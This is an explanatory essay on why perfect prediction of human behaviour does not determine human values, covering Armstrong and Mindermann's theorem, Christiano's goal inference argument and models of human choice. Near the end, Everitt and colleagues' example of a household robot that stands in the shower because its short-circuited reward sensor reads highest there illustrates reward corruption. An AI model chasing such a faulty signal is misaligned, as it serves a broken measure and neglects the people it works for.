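# Why perfect prediction of human behaviour does not determine human values

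## Behaviour, goals and the link between them

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do. Economists do this formally when they estimate preferences from purchases, and computer scientists have written programs that infer goals from records of people driving or choosing a route. Every such inference depends on both the behaviour and some view of how goals produce behaviour. When a dinner guest reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass of wine, observers immediately conclude that the guest wanted the salt, because they already assume that people sometimes fumble. Without that assumption, they would have as much reason to think the guest wanted to spill the wine.

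Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation cannot determine the person's goals from that knowledge alone, because many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them lead to the same behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long worked on versions of this problem. It now has practical importance in artificial intelligence, where one proposal for making capable systems act in people's interests is to have them learn those interests by observing people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) defined precise terms for the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

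A person lies down on the sofa after work every weekday and later says they wish they had gone running. At weekends they do run. Two friends could agree on every fact about when this person runs, rests and complains, yet disagree about whether the resting is a preference or a mistake. One thinks the person likes to rest after work and that the wish is just the kind of thing people say, so this friend would leave them in peace. The other thinks the person wants to run but gives in to tiredness, and would encourage them to run after work.

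A simplified version has two situations, a weekday evening and a weekend morning, and two actions, running and resting. The person's actions don't affect which situation comes next, so there is no need to plan ahead. The person rests on weekday evenings and runs on weekend mornings.

### What a perfect predictor knows

A *policy* is a rule for what a person does in every situation. This sense of the word comes from machine learning. Economists usually use it to mean taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The toy case allows four policies: always run, always rest, run only on weekday evenings, or run only on weekend mornings. The person follows the last one.

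A real person's policy is far larger. Paul Christiano, who posed an influential version of the puzzle, pictures it as a lookup table that lists what the person would do next after every sequence of observations they could have. The past is therefore part of the situation, so resting on Tuesday after a run on Monday can be a different entry from resting on Tuesday after a week on the sofa. Speech counts as action, so the table also includes saying "I wish I had gone running" and the person's answer to any question anyone could ask. Armstrong and Mindermann also include situations in which someone manipulates or coerces the person, from misleading advertisements to forced brain surgery. Most of these situations will never arise, but the policy still covers them, and "behaviour" here means the whole policy.

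A *perfect predictor* is a learner that knows a person's policy exactly. It learns nothing from watching the person, because it could have predicted whatever it sees.

No perfect predictor of human behaviour exists. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested a language model called Chiron on about 1.4 million decisions from 288,307 personal records, covering 36 domains of behaviour. It predicts individuals' choices up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than the leading general-purpose models. This relative gain doesn't show how much error remains, but Chiron is certainly far from a full lookup table. That shortfall hardly matters for the question of values, because better prediction brings a learner closer to knowing the policy, and the puzzle assumes that the learner already knows it. Ye and colleagues also use Chiron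 to measure psychological traits, and they check the measurements against what people report about themselves. But filling in a questionnaire is also behaviour, so even a perfect match would only add another fact about the policy.

Because the policy covers every situation, the two friends cannot be disagreeing for lack of behavioural data. If it covered only the situations that actually come up, an observer could always hope that the next observation would settle the matter. Most people would want to know more about the person on the sofa, such as whether they run on a Tuesday after a day off work, or would run if a friend rang the bell or for fifty pounds. They might also ask whether, a month later and in a calm moment, the person still says they would rather have run. A perfect predictor can answer all of these questions without an experiment.

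### Reward functions, planners and regret

The friends disagree about the person's goal, which can be written as a *reward function*. This gives each combination of situation and action a number for how much the person values it. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any number from −1 to 1. The toy case needs only 0 and 1, so its four combinations allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 reward functions. One of them gives 1 to running in both situations and 0 to resting. Another gives 0 to everything, and describes someone who does not care whether they run or rest.

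A person's behaviour depends on both their goals and their *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Skill, foresight, habit, laziness and bias are all part of p. The easiest planner to picture is the rational one, which picks the higher-scoring action in each situation (and rests, say, when the scores are equal). Another, the tired planner, is rational at weekends but rests on weekday evenings whatever the reward function.

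A planner must return a policy for every reward function, including the fifteen that the person does not have. It therefore specifies how the person would behave if they wanted something else. The lookup table does not contain this information, because its entries cover only changes in the person's situation. Even the toy case has 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion, most of them bizarre.

A planner and a reward function together make a *planner-reward pair*. The pair is *compatible* with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, returns that policy. The first friend's opinion pairs the rational planner with a reward function that gives 1 to resting on weekday evenings and running on weekend mornings. The second friend's opinion pairs the tired planner with a reward function that gives 1 to running in both situations. Both planners return rest on weekdays and run at weekends, so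 both pairs are compatible with what the person does, as are many others. The *intended pair* is the one that matches considered human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong. From the description so far, either friend's pair could be the intended one for the person on the sofa.

*Regret* is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, as measured by a given reward function. It is written Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the total reward from following π under R and V\*(R) is the highest total possible under any policy. The results below are for the person's actual policy under four of the sixteen reward functions, with each of the two situations counted once.

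| The reward function gives 1 to | The person's policy earns | The best policy earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| running in both situations | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| resting on weekday evenings and running on weekend mornings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| running on weekday evenings and resting on weekend mornings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret in the technical sense has little to do with the feeling. Someone may complain every night about the run they missed and still have a technical regret of zero, if their reward function is the one in the second row.

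Suppose a machine arranges the person's week. If it accepts the second friend's account and gets them to run on Tuesdays, but they actually value their weekday rest, they end up with 1 when they could have had 2. If it leaves them on the sofa, but they value running in both situations, they also lose 1. By this measure, leaving people as they are is no safer than interfering.

### What a reward function is for

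In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, and a designer normally supplies the reward function. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for behaviour that the observer takes to be optimal. Most later methods assume that people act optimally apart from some random noise. Both approaches fix the planner (defined above) in advance and search only for the reward function. Even then, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

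Designers use the method partly because they often cannot write the reward function themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving. A driver balances a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could weight these aims correctly, but they could drive competently, and showing a learner how to drive is much easier than specifying the weights.

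Programs can also copy an expert without inferring rewards, and often this is enough. Rawat and Rust describe this approach, behavioural cloning, as learning a person's decision rule from examples of situations and actions, without assuming that the actions are good. It works less well when circumstances change. A car that retraced an expert's path down the motorway would crash because the traffic is different every time, but the expert's reasons for steering that way would still apply. Inferring such reasons also works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a route-preference function to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

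Economists use preferences in a similar way. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used these estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that lowering the car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

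Much of this advantage disappears for a perfect predictor, because its lookup table already covers every pattern of traffic and everything each Dane would buy under any tax. The table does not record whether a tax would leave the Danes better off, since that depends on what they value as well as on what they would do.

The other reason for wanting a reward function is that it lets a machine do better than the person it learned from. This reason still holds when prediction is perfect because, as Christiano observes, a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to mimicry. A perfect copy of the person on the sofa would rest every weekday evening, whether or not that is a mistake.

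Abbeel and Ng's algorithm assumes that an expert driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions or time in the middle lane, with unknown weights w. The value of any way of driving is then w · μ, where μ lists how much of each feature the driving accumulates over time, with later amounts counting for less. A learner that matches the expert's μ therefore matches the expert's score, whatever w is. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may not find the true reward function. It does not need to, because it is designed only to equal the expert. To drive better than the expert by the expert's own standard, the learner would need some information about w.

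### Short explanations and long ones

An observer choosing between compatible pairs of planner and reward function faces much the same problem as someone reading a watch. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the watch shows 1pm. It may be 1pm, but it may also be 3pm with the watch two hours slow, or 10am after a friend set the watch three hours forward. All three explanations fit what the watch shows. The true time corresponds to the reward function, and whatever is wrong with the watch corresponds to the planner. People still believe it is 1pm, and to defend that belief they have to hold that some explanations deserve more credence than others before any evidence comes in. Statisticians call this initial credence a prior.

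Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable, is one way to choose between explanations. Applying it rigorously requires a measure of simplicity. The most general one in use is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) illustrate it in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with a string of ten thousand 1s, which has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it by repeating "print 1". If a string of the same size instead records ten thousand coin tosses as 1s and 0s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. Similarly, a diary of someone who runs every Saturday and Sunday and on no other day has a much shorter description than a diary of someone who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to run.

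Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching programming languages changes an object's description length by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every object and roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. They also note that no program can compute description length in general, so the measure is useful mainly in theory.

A *simplicity prior* gives higher starting probability to explanations with shorter description length. In the common version, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. *Randomness* justifies the halving by supposing that coin tosses generate a computer's program, in which case a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The description length of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that produces both parts.

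In most applications, the prior matters less as observations accumulate, because rival hypotheses make different predictions and the evidence eventually outweighs their initial probabilities. But compatible pairs all predict the same policy, so no observation of the person can favour one over another, and they keep the order in which the prior ranked them.

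## The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued informally that better prediction of people will not by itself reveal what they want. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, reprinted the post in 2018.

Christiano starts from a plan he likes, in which a machine observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, asking questions along the way. Engineers can build simple versions of this now, and they would get a fairly clear warning if their ability to control such systems fell behind their ability to build them. But the plan assumes that a person is a rational agent with imperfections, and someone can separate those imperfections from the person's values. Christiano isolates this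 assumption by setting aside every other difficulty.

### What makes the problem easy

The solver gets unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, in the form of the lookup table. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

With unlimited computing power and the table, a method can't fail because it is too slow or lacks data. The answer could be a ranking of possible lives or a description in plain English instead of a reward function, and it only has to be roughly right. Christiano adds that imagining a person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe would make the problem easier, but still very tough.

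A solver might begin by looking up how the person would answer if asked what they want. But the table contains thousands of answers, one for each wording of the question and each situation in which it is asked, such as on a Monday morning or after drinking. Where the answers conflict, the solver has to decide which to trust, because the table has no ranking of them.

Christiano thought researchers had made very little headway on the general problem. He cared about the problem because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people fairly well and perform as well as human experts, even if no one worked on safety. He wanted to know what else people would need to understand to control such machines.

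### Why accuracy leads only to mimicry

In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better model. Christiano's central argument is that this rule gives no guidance when the aim is to do better than the person being modelled. A machine that acts on an exact model of someone does whatever that person would have done, so it falls equally short of the best choice. For example, a perfect copy of a doctor who overprescribes antibiotics will also overprescribe them.

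To do better than the person, the machine has to depart from the person's policy. In goal inference, the *error model* specifies which parts of that policy to change and which to keep. It is an assumption about how people's choices depart from what would best serve their goals. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." The first friend's account of the person on the sofa allows for no errors, so it leaves a machine with nothing to improve. The second friend's account treats the weekday rest as an error caused by tiredness, so the machine would only add a weekday run. In general, the most that a machine can expect to gain over the person is the regret that its error model attributes to them.

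A learner can't infer the error model from data as it does everything else. Training rewards it only for matching predicted choices to actual ones, and both friends' views predict those choices perfectly. (A later theorem shows that every possible goal can fit the same behaviour, given a suitable error model.) If the learner ends up with one friend's view, it does so because of how its designers set it up. This requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake that no observation of behaviour can establish.

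Designers could try to write the error model themselves. When Christiano wrote, some of the simple models in use added random noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Human decisions are more complicated than rational choice plus noise. Christiano describes them as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success. That standard would treat a couple's use of contraception as a mistake, which people would not want a machine to correct.

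Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. This point is weaker than the one about accuracy. The solver in the easy problem already has a complete model of behaviour, so if an error model were only as hard to write, unlimited computing power should overcome that difficulty. But the solver has no way to check whether a proposed error model is right.

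The machine may not need a full list of human mistakes. A short list of familiar limitations, such as missing information or too little time to think, might keep it from doing anything disastrous, even if it never learned whether a town's residents would prefer a tram or a bypass. The short list would still be a normative assumption, but most people would probably accept it.

### Route planning and city design

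Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving. Drivers mostly want to arrive quickly, safely and cheaply. They usually take a bad road because they missed a turning or didn't know about roadworks, so a model that treats bad roads as occasional mistakes captures most of their behaviour. Researchers had this kind of success when they derived route recommendations from Google Maps trips.

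He thinks the same approach probably can't work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because such decisions have consequences far beyond one simple domain. A councillor who has voted for fifteen years against building flats near the railway station may be wrong about what new flats do to rents, or may understand the effect and care more about a quiet neighbourhood. A machine that plans the city on the councillor's behalf should build the flats in the first case and leave the site alone in the second. An error model that allows only for occasional slips will treat fifteen years of consistent votes as a firm preference, even if every vote rested on the same false belief. There is also no generally accepted measure of a city's success that would reveal the mistake, in the way that a late arrival reveals a driver's wrong turning.

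Christiano allows that inference in simple domains could be a building block for something more ambitious, but he doesn't think it would be trivial.

He also thinks the problem may have no answer. Enough progress in cognitive science might solve it, but he thinks it much more likely that the answer will be "Your question wasn't well defined." Perhaps one process in the brain of the person on the sofa favours resting, another produces the wish to have gone running, and nothing makes either one the person's real goal. The two friends would then be arguing about a fact that doesn't exist, and even evidence other than behaviour couldn't settle the argument. A machine that arranges the person's week would still have to plan Tuesday evening, so someone would have to decide what to count as the goal.

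### How close real predictors come

Christiano's forecast about prediction has held up fairly well. The best-known attempt to predict human behaviour is Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and transcribed the experiments into ordinary language by hand. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers then kept the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, fixed and trained a small set of extra ones (0.15% as many) to predict each participant's next response.

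The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(q) over all responses, where q is the probability the model gave to the response the person actually made. Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0, and one that guessed at random between two options would score 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen in training: a version of a training task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, a slot-machine task with three machines, and logic questions from a law school admission test.

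| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It outperformed those models in all but one experiment. That is impressive for a single model, but still far less accurate than Christiano's lookup table would be. Some of the gap may exist because the transcripts cover only one session in a laboratory, whereas the table accounts for everything the person has ever observed.

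Critics have asked whether Centaur behaves like a person when it runs on its own. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that the simple rule "repeat the last choice" can predict most of what a gambler does, because gamblers mostly repeat themselves. But if the rule played on its own, it would stay with the same machine indefinitely. They gave Centaur two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped the odds after fifty rounds. People normally change machines within several rounds of such a swap, but in some runs Centaur never changed. It also didn't explore more when more rounds remained, as people tend to do, although Binz and colleagues had found human-like exploration in their own simulations of the same task.

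A complete lookup table would pass this test, because following the table at every step produces a run the person could have produced. Centaur's failures therefore mean that its predictions are wrong for some histories that its own choices create, and a policy has to cover hypothetical situations of that kind.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which Centaur predicts people's choices especially well and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur did worse, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate. If so, a model can predict someone's choices quite well with no information about what the person was trying to achieve. Other cognitive scientists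 object that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond faster than any human (Science, 2025). *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human mind could produce.

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) introduced CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters that predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. When CORE ran on its own, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported by the original experimenters. It consists of layers of memory that store and retrieve associations, with no explicit planning mechanism and no component that represents a goal.

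Predicting a particular individual remains harder. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) compared language models on data from 208,021 participants. Telling a model someone's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers barely changed how well it predicted that person's choices. The training that turns language models into helpful assistants made them slightly worse at predicting people. Past behaviour helps more than personal details. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma et al., 2026) followed 591 people across several tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When the model predicted decisions about risk and delay using only a different kind of task, it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 49%, compared with 45% for Centaur. Chiron, the broader model from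 Ye and colleagues, has an average accuracy of 0.504 on individual answers and choices across 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

Centaur and CORE produce a probability for each possible next response. CORE, for example, outputs the probability of pressing each of 26 buttons. Neither model's output shows whether pressing a button was a mistake.

Chiron produces scores for values, including the basic human values that psychologists measure with standard questionnaires. Ye and colleagues trained those scores partly on people's self-reports and partly on questionnaire answers scored with the official keys. These keys reflect a psychologist's view of which answers indicate which values. Chiron's scores therefore depend on a normative assumption that its designers put in, and its accuracy at predicting behaviour doesn't test that assumption.

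More readable models don't help with this either. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive theories as short programs. These programs predict choices at least as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues had already arrived at such a theory in their Centaur study, for an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each. Their formula adds a weight to a product's score for each expert who approves of it. The weights, from the most reliable expert to the least, are σ·(1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ)·(1, 1, 1, 1), where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that they fit to each person's choices. The formula fit people's choices as well as Centaur did.

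A shopper with σ = 0.8 is choosing between two products. Only the best expert approves product A, and only the two least reliable experts approve product B. Product A scores 1 and product B scores 0.7, so the shopper leans towards A. One of the standard strategies in the original experiment gives the experts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which makes B the better product, with 1.3 against 0.9. The shopper may trust the best expert too much, or may care more about that expert's approval than about the others'. The formula predicts the same choice in both cases, with the same σ of 0.8.

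### Reflection in place of inference

Christiano does not expect much progress on inferring values from behaviour. He prefers to define a person's values as whatever the person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time, an approach he calls *indirect normativity*. In one version, the person lives in a comfortable virtual environment with as much time as they need, and eventually rates every action the machine could take on a scale from 0 to 1. The person corrects their own mistakes while reflecting, so nobody has to separate their goals from their mistakes, and the machine only needs to predict the ratings.

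A perfect predictor can use the lookup table to simulate a person reaching a verdict. Let E be the environment, a rule for what the person observes next given everything that has happened so far. The predictor looks up the person's first response, uses E to work out what they see next, looks up their response to that, and continues for T steps. The last response is the verdict. It depends on the person's policy π, on E and on T, but the table supplies only π, so someone has to choose E and T.

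The choice of how someone reflects could greatly affect what they conclude. If the person on the sofa spends a month reflecting with honest books about exercise and health, they might conclude that they should run on weekday evenings. If they spend the month with equally honest friends who think guilt about resting does people more harm than resting does, they might conclude that the sofa was fine. We could use a perfect predictor to learn both conclusions exactly, but not to determine which way of spending the month was right.

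Christiano's answer is to let the reflection continue until the conclusions stop changing. If nearly every reasonable environment led to the same conclusion, it would hardly matter which one the designers picked, and a perfect predictor could check this by working through millions of them. This is an advantage over inference, where both friends' accounts fit the whole table and there is nothing further to check. But someone still has to decide which environments are reasonable. The policy also covers what the person would conclude after brainwashing, or after a century alone in a room, and those conclusions might be stable too. Ruling out brainwashing while allowing a persuasive lecture is a normative assumption, and so is letting the final conclusion override what the person wants today.

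Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in an online exchange with Christiano that a good inference method would make the staged reflection unnecessary. Her own proposal is to infer the goal that a person's behaviour pursues most intelligently. Christiano raised the example of a committee whose members have not yet found a good compromise. He couldn't see how to infer the eventual compromise from the committee's current decisions without working out how the members would deliberate and following that deliberation through.

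Kosoy answered with the example of a patient who picks a homeopathic pill in a hurry but would choose conventional medicine after time to think about the evidence. A method that accounts for limited thinking would attribute the first choice to haste and infer that the patient wants the pill that works. Nobody would need to design a particular environment for the patient to think in. She also objected that simulating such long reflection would take too much computation, so a machine would have to reason about the outcome without running the simulation. Christiano agreed that no known technique could do this.

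Their proposals are more alike than the dispute suggests, since both give more weight to what people choose after thinking than to what they choose in a hurry. This is an assumption about which behaviour to trust, though a widely accepted one. People tell each other to sleep on a big decision, to hear the other side and not to sign anything while drunk. The best argument for Christiano's alternative is that it is probably easier to agree on conditions for thinking well than to list every way people go wrong.

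Outside the thought experiment, current models are poorly suited to predicting long reflection. The experiments behind CORE typically last less than an hour, and Binz and Schulz note that their data don't show how people learn over weeks or months. A simulation of years of reflection would also have to use its own earlier outputs as input. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur this way for a hundred rounds of a gambling game, and in some runs it was still playing the losing machine at the end.

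## Every behaviour is compatible with every goal

Christiano argued informally that predicting behaviour does not determine the error model, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem to the same effect. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that maps R to π, so that p(R) = π. Whatever a person does is therefore compatible with any goal, given a planner that produces that behaviour from that goal.

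To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, including R. For the person on the sofa, this planner produces rest on weekday evenings and running on weekend mornings from any of the sixteen reward functions. An observer could pair it with a love of running, a hatred of running or complete indifference and predict the person's week perfectly each time.

The theorem has a converse for planners. If a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so, and the planner and that reward function form a compatible pair. This is true by definition, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it "even more trivial" than the main claim. A policy therefore rules out only the planners that never produce it, such as one that makes everybody run all the time.

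### Counting the planners

The planner in the proof is odd because it produces the same behaviour whatever the person's goals are. Requiring planners to respond to goals would exclude it, but the toy case shows that this barely helps.

Each of the 4¹⁶ planners assigns one of the four policies to each of the sixteen reward functions. One of these reward functions gives 1 to running and 0 to resting in both situations. To produce the person's behaviour from it, a planner must assign it the person's policy, but can assign any policy to the other fifteen. That leaves 4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824 planners. They include the tired planner, and only one of them is the planner from the proof.

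Every reward function has the same number of planners that would explain the behaviour. Even the one that gives 1 to everything the person avoids and 0 to everything they do has 1,073,741,824.

Suppose an observer thinks that all planners are equally likely, whatever the person's goal. Exactly a quarter of the planners turn any given reward function into the person's policy, so P(π | R) = ¼ for every R. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

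P(R | π) = P(π | R) × P(R) / P(π) = ¼ × P(R) / ¼ = P(R).

An observer who is 70% confident that a person loves running will still be 70% confident after learning everything that person will ever do.

From the person's policy, the observer can eliminate three quarters of the 16 × 4¹⁶ (about 68.7 billion) pairs of planner and reward function, but the share eliminated is the same for every reward function. The observer can rule out only about 1% of planners altogether, the 3¹⁶ that never return the person's policy, whatever the reward function.

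*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) expresses the shortfall as the inequality H(R, p) > H(π). H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If all pairs in the toy case are equally likely, it takes 36 such answers to identify the pair and only two to identify the policy, so a perfect predictor of this person would still be missing 34.

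### Where the probabilities come from

Treating all planners as equally likely is itself an assumption. The general formula for the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The first factor is 1 if the planner turns R into π and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the probability of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the sum has no value until someone supplies these probabilities.

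The two friends' disagreement shows how much the inferred values depend on assumptions about the planner. Suppose an observer considers only the rational planner and the tired planner, gives the tired one a probability of t, and initially considers all sixteen reward functions equally likely. The rational planner produces the person's policy from three reward functions, all of which favour running at weekends and none of which favours running on weekday evenings. The tired planner produces the policy from the same three and from a fourth, which favours running in both situations. After learning the policy, the observer gives the fourth a probability of t / (3 + t).

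| Probability of the tired planner | Probability that the person wants to run in both situations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 25% |

All three observers in the table know the policy perfectly and have made no mistake in their arithmetic. They disagree because they started with different opinions about planners, and the person's behaviour cannot show which opinion was right. (Even the observer who is certain of the planner can't identify a single reward function, which is a separate and milder problem.)

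To test the planner by changing the person's goals, the observer would need to know that the goals had changed and the planner had not. Behaviour alone can't show this, because a change in either could produce the same change in behaviour. If the person starts running on Tuesdays after a doctor talks to them, they may have come to value running, or they may have valued it all along and overcome their tiredness.

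### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of this problem. Behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner is the extra premise needed to infer the reward function from behaviour.

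The theorem on its own supports only an analogy, because many purely factual questions have the same structure. Someone who knows that a rectangle has an area of 12 can't work out its width without knowing its height, but the width is still a fact, not an "ought". Similarly, the theorem shows that knowing the policy is not enough to determine two unknowns.

Whether the person on the sofa wants to run also looks like a question about psychology. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes what people value, which researchers can study by observation, from ethical principles, which they cannot derive from observation alone. A smoker may want a cigarette whether or not they ought to want one. A reward function describes what the smoker wants, so Hume's gap arises later, when someone asks whether a machine ought to hand over the cigarette. The theorem raises an earlier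 problem, because it shows that watching people choose doesn't establish even what they value.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is also wider than the theorem's, because his "is" includes all facts, even those about the brain, while the theorem covers only behaviour. A brain scan might conceivably show that the person on the sofa wants to run, but it would not settle whether anyone ought to encourage them.

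A better case for the stronger claim depends on the meaning of "mistake". The intended pair has to show where the person goes wrong, and perhaps calling the weekday rest a mistake just means that the person ought to have run, given what matters to them. If so, nobody could find the intended pair without judging what ought to be. This view of mistakes is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

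*The Specification Trap* (2025) starts from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" and concludes that no amount of behavioural data can settle what people ought to choose. It extends this conclusion even to systems that assume a person has a utility function and estimate it by interacting with them, because the assumption only moves the gap. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports a similar conclusion about what people want, but it doesn't depend on Hume, so someone who thinks his gap is an illusion still has to accept the theorem.

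### Whether the result is trivial

The theorem has a one-line proof and may seem too obvious to matter. In the published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2018, one reviewer saw little novelty in the theorem and its consequences for regret. The reviewer thought *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the important part. That paper studies machines whose reward signal may be false, and its unknown source of corruption plays the same role as the unknown planner in the theorem. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

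Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising because, if every kind of corruption is possible, the reward signal has no real connection to the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann concede something similar about planners. One reviewer still valued their paper's generality, since its set-up covers many methods of inferring goals at once.

Another reviewer raised a seemingly more serious objection, that researchers already knew behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous and that their methods perform close to the expert anyway. That is a good defence of methods that only need to match an expert, but not of methods meant to improve on one, because two goals can fit the same behaviour exactly and still imply opposite improvements.

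*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, makes this point with a comparison to physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. This is harmless, because an engineer would build the same satellite on either theory. With preferences, the choice between explanations does matter. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because the person would want it after trying it. Both could predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a machine acting on the first would help the person cut down on coffee, while one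 acting on the second would supply heroin.

Critics can also accept all of this and say that people should simply make some sensible assumptions. In an online discussion with Armstrong, one commenter argued that there are plenty of natural ones to choose from. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and thought this was enough to reject any theory on which they wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting a particular goal is easy, but that a huge number of wrong ones would remain, and that "nobody has defined these assumptions in anything like sufficient detail".

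The commenter is right that the theorem is no argument against making assumptions. Economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from choices over time typically assume that people maximise expected reward, as Rawat and Rust describe, and they get useful results. But the sandwich doesn't count against the theorem, because it is evidence about the commenter's goals only if we assume, as most people do, that nobody makes a sandwich by mistake while trying to stab themselves. This assumption is so safe that it is easy to miss. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that such an assumption is always needed, including in cases like the person on the sofa, where reasonable people disagree about what to assume.

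### What a wrong guess can cost

A machine that doesn't know a person's reward function still has to act, and Everitt and colleagues worked out how badly it can do. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor gives the highest possible reading whenever the robot stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited the sensor, in which case the robot should get out and do something useful, such as baking cakes. But the shower reading may instead be correct and the cake reading false. Without further information, the robot cannot determine which reading is correct.

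Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same result to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of what a perfectly rational person would do. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R).

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, so it is the most that the machine could lose by following π. The maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′, so it is the largest loss that any policy could cause. Whichever policy the machine follows, its worst-case loss is at least half of that largest loss.

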